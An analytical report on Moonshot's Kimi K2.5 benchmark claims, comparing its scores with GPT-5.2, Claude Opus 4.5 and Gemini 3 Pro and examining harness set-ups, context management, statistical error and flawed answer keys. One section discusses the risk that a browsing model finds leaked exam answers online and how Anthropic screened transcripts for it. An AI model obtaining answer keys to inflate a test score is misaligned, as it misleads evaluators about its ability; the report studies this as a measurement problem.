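# Kimi K2.5's benchmark results against GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro

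## What did Moonshot release, and what did it claim?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, a large language model, on 27 January 2026. It takes in text, images and video and writes text, including code. The technology group Alibaba backs Moonshot, according to Elad (2026) in *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 Quietly Launches, Beats US AI Models on Key Tests*. K2.5 is an open-weight model, which means that Moonshot made its trained parameters public and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Moonshot compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which are closed models that customers can use only through a service.

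The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), is the fullest account of the model. It came out on 2 February, six days after the launch. NVIDIA's model page, *Kimi-K2.5*, lists 26 January as the date the parameters were uploaded, a day before Moonshot's announcement.

### The model

K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 32 billion of them (about 3%) for each token, a short chunk of text or its equivalent in an image. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing step picks eight of 384 smaller networks, called "experts", to process each token. Running the model requires storing all the parameters, but takes much less computation than using all of them for every token.

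Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by taking a late version of Kimi K2, its earlier model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and training it further on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. The Kimi Team first compared several ways of mixing the two while holding the total amount of each fixed. Including images from the beginning, at one visual token to nine of text, gave better results on all six measures than adding them late in equal parts, though some gains were under one point. The last stage of training extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, to 256,000 tokens.

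K2.5 has a thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a non-thinking mode, which Moonshot also calls "instant", that skips this reasoning. At launch, Moonshot's product site, Kimi, offered both modes, an agent mode with tools, and a trial version of Agent Swarm. In Agent Swarm, one copy of the model splits a task among sub-agents that work at the same time.

### The three rivals

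The three closed models were between seven and ten weeks old when K2.5 appeared. Google introduced Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (The Independent, *New Google AI posts top marks in ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, 2025), and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November (Willison, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December.

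A modern model can spend more or less effort on an answer, so a comparison has to state the setting. Moonshot ran Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, Gemini 3 Pro at its high thinking level, and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh", the top reasoning setting, which OpenAI introduced with that release. These are all high-effort settings, so Moonshot did not gain an unfair advantage by running its rivals at reduced effort. OpenAI also used xhigh for most of its own published scores.

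Moonshot's choice of GPT-5.2 version is more open to question. Its main table uses GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI released that version on the same day as GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger and more expensive version that OpenAI recommends for difficult questions. Moonshot included Pro only in a smaller table about Agent Swarm. This matters for the two results that Moonshot presented as the best in the world, because OpenAI had already published Pro scores on both tests (50.0% and 77.9%). OpenAI had not published Pro scores for the other three tests in Moonshot's announcement.

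### Two claims of different size

Moonshot announced K2.5 in a short social media post, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter post *Kimi K2.5*. Moonshot claimed "Global SOTA on Agentic Benchmarks", with scores of 50.2% on the full set of Humanity's Last Exam and 74.9% on BrowseComp. SOTA stands for "state of the art", the best result published so far, and in an agentic benchmark the model takes many steps with tools to finish a task. Moonshot also claimed "Open-source SOTA on Vision and Coding", with scores of 78.5% on MMMU-Pro, 86.6% on VideoMMMU and 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

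Moonshot claimed that K2.5 led every model, open or closed, on the two agentic tests, but only the open models on images, video and coding. The difference is easy to miss because the five numbers are close together. Elad, covering the launch, wrote in one passage that K2.5 "outperforms closed models like GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro", without limiting the claim to particular tests.

Moonshot does not always limit its claims to open-source models. In the longer launch post on Kimi, it calls K2.5 "the strongest open-source model to date for coding", which agrees with the announcement, but in the opening lines it claims "state-of-the-art coding and vision capabilities" without the qualifier. In the abstract of the technical report, the Kimi Team also claim state-of-the-art results in coding and vision without saying "open-source". By their own figures, at least one closed model scored higher than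 K2.5 on each of the three tests in the announcement, so the announcement's wording is more accurate.

Even the narrower claim may well be right, but Moonshot's main table includes only two other open models, which is too few to establish it. These are DeepSeek-V3.2, for text and coding, and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, for images and video, both Chinese. K2.5 beat DeepSeek by 3.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, and it beat Qwen by 9.2 points on MMMU-Pro and 6.6 on VideoMMMU. The table omits GLM-4.7, another open-weight model. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the testing firm Artificial Analysis called GLM-4.7 the previous open-weights leader on its ranking of professional work.

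### The five scores

The table below gives the headline results the Kimi Team reported, in percent. An asterisk marks a score that Moonshot says it measured itself.

| Test | What it asks | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking (xhigh) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions from many fields, some with images | 50.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
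| BrowseComp (**set-ups differ**) | Facts that take many steps of web browsing to find | 74.9 with context management, 60.6 without | 57.8 with, 37.0 without | 65.8 (one figure only) | 59.2 with, 37.8 without |
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions that combine text and images | 78.5 | 74.0 | 79.5* | 81.0 |
| VideoMMMU | Questions about knowledge that a video teaches | 86.6 | 84.4* | 85.9 | 87.6 |
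| SWE-bench Verified | Real problems in Python software, which the model must fix by changing the code | 76.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 |

"With tools" means the model may search the web, open pages and run code. The figures in the BrowseComp row come from two different set-ups, so comparing them requires caution. K2.5's headline 74.9% depends on context management, a set of rules for dropping or shortening earlier material when a long task fills the context window.

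Outside that row the gaps are modest. K2.5 leads Humanity's Last Exam by 4.4 points. It is third of four on MMMU-Pro, 2.5 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, and second on VideoMMMU, 1.0 point behind Gemini. On SWE-bench Verified it is third again, 4.1 points below Opus 4.5 and 0.6 above Gemini. Whether gaps of this size are meaningful depends on how each score was produced.

### Published scores, reruns and blanks

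Moonshot took most of its rivals' scores from public sources. OpenAI reports the same five scores for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Google DeepMind reports the same four for Gemini 3 Pro, but its model page does not list BrowseComp. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) includes Anthropic's score of 80.9% for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Where Moonshot found no public score, it tested the rival model itself under the same conditions as K2.5 and marked the score with an asterisk.

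A published score usually shows a model at its best because its maker chose the set-up, but relying on published scores means that each column of the table comes from a different set-up. Rerunning the tests removes that difference, but a competitor then runs them with instructions and tools it developed for its own model.

The asterisks are not fully reliable either. Moonshot marks GPT-5.2's 79.5% on MMMU-Pro as a rerun, but OpenAI had published exactly that figure in December, so the label is probably a mistake. During the image and video tests, GPT-5.2 returned no answer about 10% of the time, even after three retries, and Moonshot counted each failure as a wrong answer. A rerun would therefore most likely have scored below OpenAI's figure. Moonshot warns that its GPT-5.2 scores on such tests may be too low. The warning applies to many of the less prominent image and video scores, but does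 not seem to apply to the two headline rows, where the GPT-5.2 figures match OpenAI's.

Some table entries changed between the launch and the technical report. In the launch table that NVIDIA reproduces, GPT-5.2 scores 82.1% on Video-MME, a video test, with no asterisk. In the technical report a week later, the Kimi Team gave the score as 86.0% and marked it with an asterisk.

A dash for GPT-5.2 means that Moonshot did not test it. Moonshot says it skipped some of the expensive tests because it could not get stable access to OpenAI's service. Seven tests in the main table have no GPT-5.2 score for this reason, including the search test WideSearch and the coding test LiveCodeBench. When K2.5 has the highest score on one of those tests, it leads only the models that were tested. GPT-5.2 has a score on all five headline tests, though its second figure on BrowseComp is missing.

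### Why the set-up matters

A test harness is the software around a model in a test. It supplies the tools and instructions, limits the number of steps and controls what happens when the context window fills up. The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses.

K2.5's BrowseComp score depended on how Moonshot handled tasks that overflowed the context window. K2.5 scored 60.6% when those tasks counted as failures. With the same questions and model, it scored 74.9%, or 14.3 points higher, under a rule called discard-all, which deletes the accumulated history once it passes a set length and lets the model continue. The rule came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores with and without context management are about 21 points apart. No gap between K2.5 and a rival in the other four rows is close to that large.

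Other parts of the harness are less visible. In its standing instructions for Humanity's Last Exam and the web-search tests, Moonshot told K2.5 that each problem was "Very Difficult" and that it must use tools. For SWE-bench Verified, the company wrote its own harness with six simple tools, such as one for viewing a file and one for replacing text. Moonshot reports K2.5's SWE-bench Verified result in non-thinking mode, where it did best, although the launch post's general notes describe K2.5's scores as thinking-mode results.

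Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so many companies can host it, and not all of them run it equally well. Moonshot advises anyone who wants to reproduce the scores to use its own service or to choose another host with the help of its accuracy checker.

### Chance error

Moonshot ran K2.5 with some randomness in its choice of words, the usual practice, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Averaging several runs smooths this out. The Kimi Team averaged three runs for the image and video tests and five for coding. BrowseComp got a single run, and so, it appears, did Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The two scores behind the claim to lead the world are therefore the ones with the least averaging behind them. (For two mathematics contests the launch post gives 32 runs and the technical report 64, with identical scores.)

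Repeated runs leave another source of chance untouched, which is the choice of questions. A test is a sample from all the questions its authors might have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of the chance error in a score. For a single run on a test with *n* questions, where the model gets a share *p* of them right, it is

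standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The formula comes from counting each question as 1 or 0. A quantity that equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, and taking the square root converts the result to the units of the score. If a model answers half of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A common rule of thumb allows about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true ability from about 40% to 60%. With 400 questions, the standard error would halve to 2.5 points.

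The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because both scores contain error. If each score has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. Models usually answer the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones, which makes the error in the gap somewhat smaller. Calculating how much smaller requires the results for each question, but Moonshot's main table gives only totals, with no error margins. The formula also leaves out differences in the harness, such as tools or context management, and a longer test would reduce the standard error but not the effect of those differences.

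## Did Kimi K2.5 lead on Humanity's Last Exam?

With tools, K2.5 scored 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, beating all three rivals in Moonshot's main table by more than chance would probably explain. It was level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which Moonshot left out of that table. Without tools, K2.5 scored below all three rivals in the table. Search, browsing and code raised its score by 20.1 points, far more than tools raised any rival's, so how to interpret the 50.2% depends a good deal on where those points came from.

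### The exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised the exam because leading models were already scoring above 90% on older academic tests. The questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The exam had 3,000 questions in an early version of that paper, and the final exam has 2,500. About 14% of them include an image. About 24% are multiple choice, and the rest require a short answer. Mathematics makes up 45% of the text-only questions, computer science about 10%, and biology and medicine together about 10%, according to *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning.

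Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to try each question on several leading AI models, and the organisers wanted questions that the models got wrong. Expert reviewers then rated the remaining questions in two rounds, but they did not have to check the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers also removed questions that a model could answer by looking them up on the web, so a simple search should not add much to a score.

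Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader, comparing each model's final answer with the answer key, because the same correct answer can be written in different ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, names a different grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Moonshot does not name the grader it used for K2.5.

### Scores with and without tools

The table shows both scores for each model, in percent. The last column divides the gain by the share of questions the model missed without tools.

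| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.1 | 50.2 | 20.1 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 43.2 | 12.4 | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (xhigh) | 34.5 | 45.5 | 11.0 | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | 8.3 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6 | 50.0 | 13.4 | 21% |

K2.5 started lowest, so it had the most room to improve, but the last column shows that this explains very little of the difference. All five models missed between 62% and 70% of the questions without tools. K2.5 recovered 29% of its misses, while Gemini 3 Pro recovered 13%. (These are net figures, because tools can also lead a model away from an answer it would have got right.)

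Moonshot also reports K2.5's scores separately for text and image questions. With tools it scored 51.8% on text and 39.8% on images, and without tools 31.5% and 21.3%. Those figures make it possible to check that the headline score covers the whole exam. If *w* is the share of text questions, then

51.8*w* + 39.8(1 − *w*) = 50.2

which gives *w* = 10.4 / 12.0, or about 87%. The scores without tools give 86%. *ReThinker* puts the number of text-only questions at 2,158, which is 86.3% of 2,500, and the small differences come from rounding in the published scores.

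Some developers report scores only for the text-only part of the exam, which is easier. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores in Moonshot's table, 25.1% without tools and 40.8% with them, are text-only. K2.5 scored 51.8% on the text-only part with tools, 11.0 points ahead of DeepSeek. Comparing DeepSeek's score with the 50.2% headline figure would understate K2.5's lead.

### The size of the lead

Because the exam has 2,500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of only √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,500) = 0.01, or 1.0 point, and the gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. K2.5's 4.4-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro amounts to 110 questions and is just over three standard errors. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large about twice in a thousand comparisons. K2.5's leads over GPT-5.2 Thinking (4.7 points) and Opus 4.5 (7.0 points) are larger.

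Without tools, by the same arithmetic, K2.5's 0.7-point deficit to Opus 4.5 is about 18 questions and could easily be luck. Its deficits to GPT-5.2 Thinking (4.4 points) and Gemini 3 Pro (7.4 points) are too big to be luck. K2.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking therefore roughly swap places depending on whether they have tools.

OpenAI reported a score of 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro, with search and Python, almost seven weeks before Moonshot released K2.5. K2.5 scored 0.2 points higher, a difference of about five questions in 2,500. Because both scores are rounded, the true difference could be anywhere from three to seven questions. The 0.2-point difference is about a seventh of a standard error, so either model could come out ahead if both companies ran the exam again. Moonshot could describe K2.5's score as a record, but the evidence supports only a tie with OpenAI's strongest version.

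The standard error is too small for luck to be the main reason for the 4.4-point difference. Differences in test set-up could still explain it, because Moonshot took all three rivals' exam scores from published sources.

### Why tools helped K2.5 so much

Moonshot trained K2.5 extensively on tasks similar in form to exam questions that have short answers and allow tools. *Kimi K2.5* describes a first stage that used example answers to teach reasoning and precise tool use. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Their software gave the model tools and ran up to 100,000 such tasks at once. When an answer could be checked automatically, the reward depended on the result.

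The training may also help explain K2.5's 18.5-point gain on image questions, which was nearly as large as its gain on text. Moonshot taught the model to work on pictures by writing Python code, for example to count objects or estimate their size. It can use those skills in the exam only when it has a code tool. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also train their models to use tools, and Moonshot gives no figure for how much its own training contributed to the 20.1 points.

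Another possible reason is that K2.5 has weaker factual recall, so it benefits more from looking facts up. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% and K2.5 scored 36.9%. Consistent with this explanation, Gemini gained least from tools and K2.5 gained most. But recall can only be part of the explanation, because GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 38.9% on SimpleQA Verified, just 2.0 points above K2.5, yet tools raised its exam score by only 11.0 points.

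#### The harness

Moonshot told K2.5 that every problem was very difficult and required it to use tools. It also instructed the model to confirm uncertain information by searching, prefer trustworthy sources and do calculations in code. These instructions are sensible for the exam, and they probably also stopped K2.5 from answering too quickly from memory, a real risk for a model with weak recall. Moonshot did not publish a score without them, so their effect is unknown.

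Moonshot also used context management on the exam. Once the text passed a set length, the harness deleted the results of all earlier tool calls and kept only the latest round. K2.5's own reasoning from every step stayed in place, so the model lost the pages it had read but kept its thoughts about them. This rule is gentler than discard-all, which Moonshot used on BrowseComp. (One footnote in the launch post implies that BrowseComp was the only search test with any context management, but another footnote and the technical report both describe the rule for the exam.)

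The rivals' set-ups differed, as far as their makers describe them. OpenAI lists search and Python as the tools, but its announcement doesn't say what instructions the model received or what happened when its context window filled up. Anthropic describes its methods in more detail for Opus 4.6, which could search, open pages and run code, and summarised its earlier work every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. Anthropic published this description after Moonshot's table appeared, so it may not match the run that produced Opus 4.5's 43.2%.

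These differences could plausibly have changed the scores by several points in either direction. A rival might have scored higher with Moonshot's instructions, or K2.5 might have scored higher if it had been allowed 3 million tokens. Running all four models in the same harness would help settle whether K2.5 led.

#### Answers found online

The exam's questions and answers are public, so a model with a browser might find the answer key. Moonshot's one precaution was to block access to Hugging Face, the site where AI developers share models and datasets. It mentions this in a footnote to its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, but not in the technical report's account of the set-up.

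That blocks the most obvious source of answers, but papers, discussion threads and code repositories also reproduce exam questions, often with their answers. Anthropic went further with Opus 4.6 by blocking a list of sites and having Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript for signs that Opus 4.6 had found an answer on a page about the exam. Staff then reviewed the suspicious cases and marked the confirmed ones wrong. Moonshot doesn't describe a comparable check.

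Anthropic reports that an improved check found three more cases of leakage that a blocklist and an earlier review had both missed, which lowered the Opus 4.6 score by 0.1 points. Anthropic does not say how many cases the earlier review caught, so this 0.1-point change cannot be used to estimate the leakage in a run with one blocked site and no review.

If Gemini 3 Pro had no help from leaked answer keys, about 110 of K2.5's roughly 1,255 correct answers, or 9%, would have to come from such leaks to account for its whole lead over Gemini. That would be a lot, though nothing Moonshot has published rules it out. Just five leaked answers would be enough to decide the comparison with GPT-5.2 Pro.

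### Wrong answers in the exam

Some of the exam's official answers are wrong, partly because the organisers chose questions that leading models seemed to get wrong. If a contributor submits a question with a mistaken answer, the models may solve it correctly but not match the key, so the question looks hard and passes this filter. Bad questions therefore get through more easily than good ones, and reviewers with a five-minute limit will not catch them all.

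*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes a check of the exam's official answers by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research. FutureHouse used a literature-search agent and independent experts to review 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. For example, the official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and may not be noble.

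The organisers then ran their own checks and got lower figures. Phan and colleagues report that experts disputed 15.4% of answers across the exam and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and backs Moonshot. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which isn't graded, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Their test results give a rough estimate of how many questions had flaws that affect scores. Corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 7.8 points on the full text-only exam and by 29.9 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed.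 If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of that exam. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 also give 26%.

One correction concerned speculative decoding, a method in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. The question asked how often the larger model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because the two models' calculations would use different software routines, producing tiny numerical differences. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, so Zhai and colleagues changed the key to that.

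They used AI models to test the questions and propose repairs, so some revised answers may have moved closer to the answers models tend to produce, which would raise every model's score. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

#### Effect on the comparison

Wrong answers in the key don't necessarily favour any model. If every model is marked wrong on those questions, the gaps between models look smaller than they are. With 15.4% of the key wrong and no model ever matching a wrong answer, K2.5's 4.4-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro would be about 5.2 points on the sound questions.

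Correcting the benchmark raised some models' scores more than others. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on text questions without tools, before and after their corrections, and averaged five runs. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, GPT-5.2 (at the "high" setting, one step below xhigh) from 33.4% to 43.3%, and Opus 4.5 from 30.0% to 38.8%. The three stayed in the same order, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The other two gaps changed by about one point each. Shifts of one to two points would leave K2.5 ahead of Gemini with tools, but they are roughly five to ten times the gap between K2.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

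Zhai and colleagues did not test K2.5, and their figures do not capture the possibility that a model searching the web may find the same misleading source as the person who wrote the question. FutureHouse suspected this in a question about how long a medicine ampoule remains usable after opening. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse interpreted the US standard to mean that the ampoule should be used immediately, and it traced the likely mistake to a set of slides that AI research tools also find and repeat. On such questions, a model that searches diligently earns a point for a wrong answer. K2.5, which gained most from tools, may have earned more of these points than its rivals, but nobody has measured this.

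### The other reasoning tests

The other eight rows under "Reasoning & General" in Moonshot's table give a better idea of K2.5's ability without search than the two for the exam. An asterisk marks a score that Moonshot measured itself.

| Test | What it measures | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking (xhigh) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | US school mathematics contest | 96.1 | 92.8 | 100 | 95.0 |
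| HMMT 2025 (February) | Harder student mathematics contest | 95.4 | 92.9* | 99.4 | 97.3* |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Olympiad problems with short answers | 81.8 | 78.5* | 86.3 | 83.1* |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 87.6 | 87.0 | 92.4 | 91.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge in many subjects | 87.1 | 89.3* | 86.7* | 90.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Recall of short facts | 36.9 | 44.1 | 38.9 | 72.1 |
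| AdvancedIF | Following complex instructions | 75.6 | 63.1 | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| LongBench v2 | Questions about very long texts | 61.0 | 64.4* | 54.5* (high) | 68.2* |

Across all ten rows, K2.5 ranks first only on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. It ranks second in two rows and third in five, and it ranks last on the exam without tools and on SimpleQA Verified.

In mathematics and science, K2.5 was close behind the leaders. On all three mathematics tests it beat Opus 4.5 and trailed GPT-5.2 Thinking, by 3.9 to 4.5 points. Two of those tests are contests with too few questions to rank models this good. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and K2.5's lead over Gemini 3 Pro there equals about a third of a question.

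GPQA-Diamond is somewhat longer, with 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts score about 65% and non-experts with web access about 34%, according to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents. K2.5's 87.6%, an average of eight runs, is far above the expert figure. It is 4.8 points below GPT-5.2 Thinking, or nine to ten questions, and 0.6 above Opus 4.5, or about one question. By the simple formula, the gap to GPT-5.2 has a standard error of about 3 points, so this test alone does not establish that GPT-5.2 is better, though GPT-5.2 also scored higher than K2.5 in mathematics and on the exam without tools.

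Moonshot's Kimi Team report that reinforcement learning on image tasks improved the model's results on text. They cite a rise from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, but that test is so short that the rise amounts to about four questions. They also cite rises from 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2 and from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro rise is the best evidence of the three because that test has some 12,000 questions.

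K2.5's 6.5-point lead over GPT-5.2 on LongBench v2 is weak evidence of how the two models compare. Moonshot otherwise ran every rival at its top setting, but it ran GPT-5.2 at "high" on this test because at xhigh the model often answered in its own words instead of picking an option as required. On AdvancedIF, K2.5 beat Opus 4.5 by 12.5 points and came second to GPT-5.2.

The widest gap in the group is on SimpleQA Verified, where Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as K2.5. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were also far behind Gemini, so the gap reflects an unusual strength of Gemini as well as a weakness of K2.5. Still, K2.5 failed to give the right answer to nearly two out of three short factual questions, which matters to anyone who uses it without search.

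## Did Kimi K2.5 lead on BrowseComp and other web-search tests?

K2.5 was one of the two strongest models on BrowseComp in January 2026. Moonshot announced its score of 74.9% as the best in the world, but OpenAI had already published a score of 77.9% for GPT-5.2 Pro. K2.5 passed Pro only with Agent Swarm, scoring 78.4%. As a single agent, it clearly beat Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Whether it beat GPT-5.2 Thinking depends on how OpenAI ran the test, which OpenAI has not described. K2.5 came first on three of four other public search tests, though two of those leads were under two points.

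### The test

Jason Wei and colleagues published BrowseComp in 2025. They wanted questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web but easy to check. The test has 1,266 questions, according to *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred language models.

An invented question of this kind might ask for a novelist who trained as a pharmacist, published a first book in the year a bridge opened in the novelist's home town, and later named a character after a schoolteacher. Anyone given the name can check the three facts in a few minutes, but finding it is hard because there are thousands of novelists to consider and probably no single web page mentions all three facts.

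Developers can now produce questions like these in bulk. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. An AI agent explores an obscure subject on the web and writes a question and answer from what it finds. Several versions of the model then attempt the question, and another agent checks every answer by searching. DeepSeek kept only the questions whose official answer proved correct and whose attempted answers were all wrong, and it trained its model on 50,275 search tasks. Moonshot also wrote artificial search tasks to train Agent Swarm. A high score on BrowseComp therefore partly reflects practice on similar problems.

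BrowseComp uses the live web, where search rankings and sites change from day to day, so two models may not get the same pages. Because of these fluctuations, Moonshot averaged four runs on two of its other search tests, but it ran BrowseComp once. A variant, BrowseComp-Plus, avoids the problem by giving every model the same 100,195 documents to search, but it covers only 830 of the questions. The open web may also contain copies of the questions with their answers, and Moonshot describes no check for that on BrowseComp.

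Most of the gaps are large compared with the chance error. A score near 75% on 1,266 questions has a standard error of 1.2 points, and the standard error of the gap between two such scores is about 1.7 points.

### One long search

On BrowseComp, K2.5 had a search tool, a web browser and a Python environment. Each step added text to the context window, including the model's reasoning, its query, the search results and any page it opened.

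Suppose K2.5 is looking for the novelist and each step adds 4,000 tokens, though the real figure varies a lot. Its 256,000-token window would hold about 64 steps. The model starts with lists of novelists who trained as pharmacists and reads about them one by one, but the right person is not on any list, and the window fills up before the model has answered. In Moonshot's first set-up, the search ended there and the question counted as wrong. K2.5 answered 767 questions correctly in that set-up, or 60.6%.

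With discard-all, the harness deletes the accumulated history before the window is full, and the model begins again from the original question. DeepSeek set the trigger at 80% of the window, which this example would reach after about 51 steps. Moonshot does not give its threshold. On the new attempt, the model might start with the bridge, find the town, look up writers born there and have the name within 20 steps. K2.5 scored 74.9% with discard-all, or 948 questions correct, a gain of 181.

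*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a paper on a medical search agent, offers an explanation for why deleting 50 steps of work helps. A full context window often means that the model adopted a bad plan early and kept following it, piling up searches that led nowhere. Deleting the history also deletes the plan, and since the model chooses its words with some randomness, the next attempt can take another route. But the deletion also removes the record of which routes were ruled out, so the model may try them again.

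*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another open-weight model, compares discard-all to giving a model several independent attempts at a question. The comparison is useful, but a test that allows several attempts usually gives credit if any of them is right. Under discard-all, the model has to decide for itself when it has found the answer, and the search ends once it gives one, even if it is wrong.

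A rough calculation shows how much restarts can add. Suppose that on each attempt a model answers correctly with probability *c*, fills its window with probability *o*, and otherwise gives a wrong answer. If it can restart as often as it needs to, its chance of eventually being right is

*c* + *oc* + *o*²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − *o*)

For K2.5, *c* is 0.606 and the final score is 0.749, which gives *o* = 0.19. About 19% of attempts would therefore have to fill the window to produce the gain that Moonshot reported. The true share is probably higher, because the formula treats all questions as equally hard, and the ones that fill the window are probably harder than average and less likely to succeed on a second attempt.

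DeepSeek's results provide a check on this reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 51.4% without context management and 67.6% with discard-all, so the same formula gives *o* = 0.24. This agrees reasonably well with DeepSeek's report that roughly 20% or more of the test cases exceeded the model's context window, which holds 128,000 tokens, half as many as K2.5's.

#### Other ways to handle a full window

DeepSeek also tried having the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. With this method, the model took 364 steps on average and scored at most 60.2%, 7.4 points below discard-all. This may be because a summary preserves a bad plan along with the useful facts, though DeepSeek did not test this. Running many separate searches and keeping the one with the fewest steps scored about as well as discard-all, but took far more steps in total.

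Other models have made gains similar to K2.5's 14.3 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 16.2 points, and discard-all added 10.6 points to QuarkMedSearch's score on BrowseComp. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), a paper that introduces a harder search test, discard-all and an extra checking step together added 14.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. K2.5's gain therefore has little to do with anything special about the model, and its rivals could probably gain from the same rule.

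However, restarting doesn't always help much. On the harder test in *LoHoSearch*, the same combination added only 6.8 points, bringing the model's score to 16.8%. If a question needs more steps than fit in one context window, the model has to start over before it can finish.

The rule also requires more computation. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a direct trade-off between the number of steps and accuracy, and reports a limit of 1,000 steps per question. DeepSeek likewise warns that comparisons of models should take into account the computation used. Moonshot gives neither a step limit nor an average step count for K2.5's 74.9%, so readers can't tell how much extra work the 181 additional answers required.

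### Matching the set-ups

The text of *Kimi K2.5* compares the model's 74.9% on BrowseComp with 65.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 37.0% for Opus 4.5 and 37.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Opus and Gemini scores are without context management, which makes K2.5's lead over those two models look about twice as large as it should. Moonshot's own table includes higher scores for both with context management. The table below ranks the published scores.

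| Score (%) | Model | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 78.4 | Kimi K2.5 | Agent Swarm |
| 77.9 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Not described |
| 74.9 | Kimi K2.5 | Discard-all |
| 67.8 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's later figure |
| 67.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Discard-all |
| 65.8 | GPT-5.2 Thinking (xhigh) | Not described |
| 60.6 | Kimi K2.5 | No context management |
| 59.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Context management, rule not named |
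| 57.8 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Context management, rule not named |
| 51.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No context management |
| 37.8 | Gemini 3 Pro | No context management |
| 37.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | No context management |

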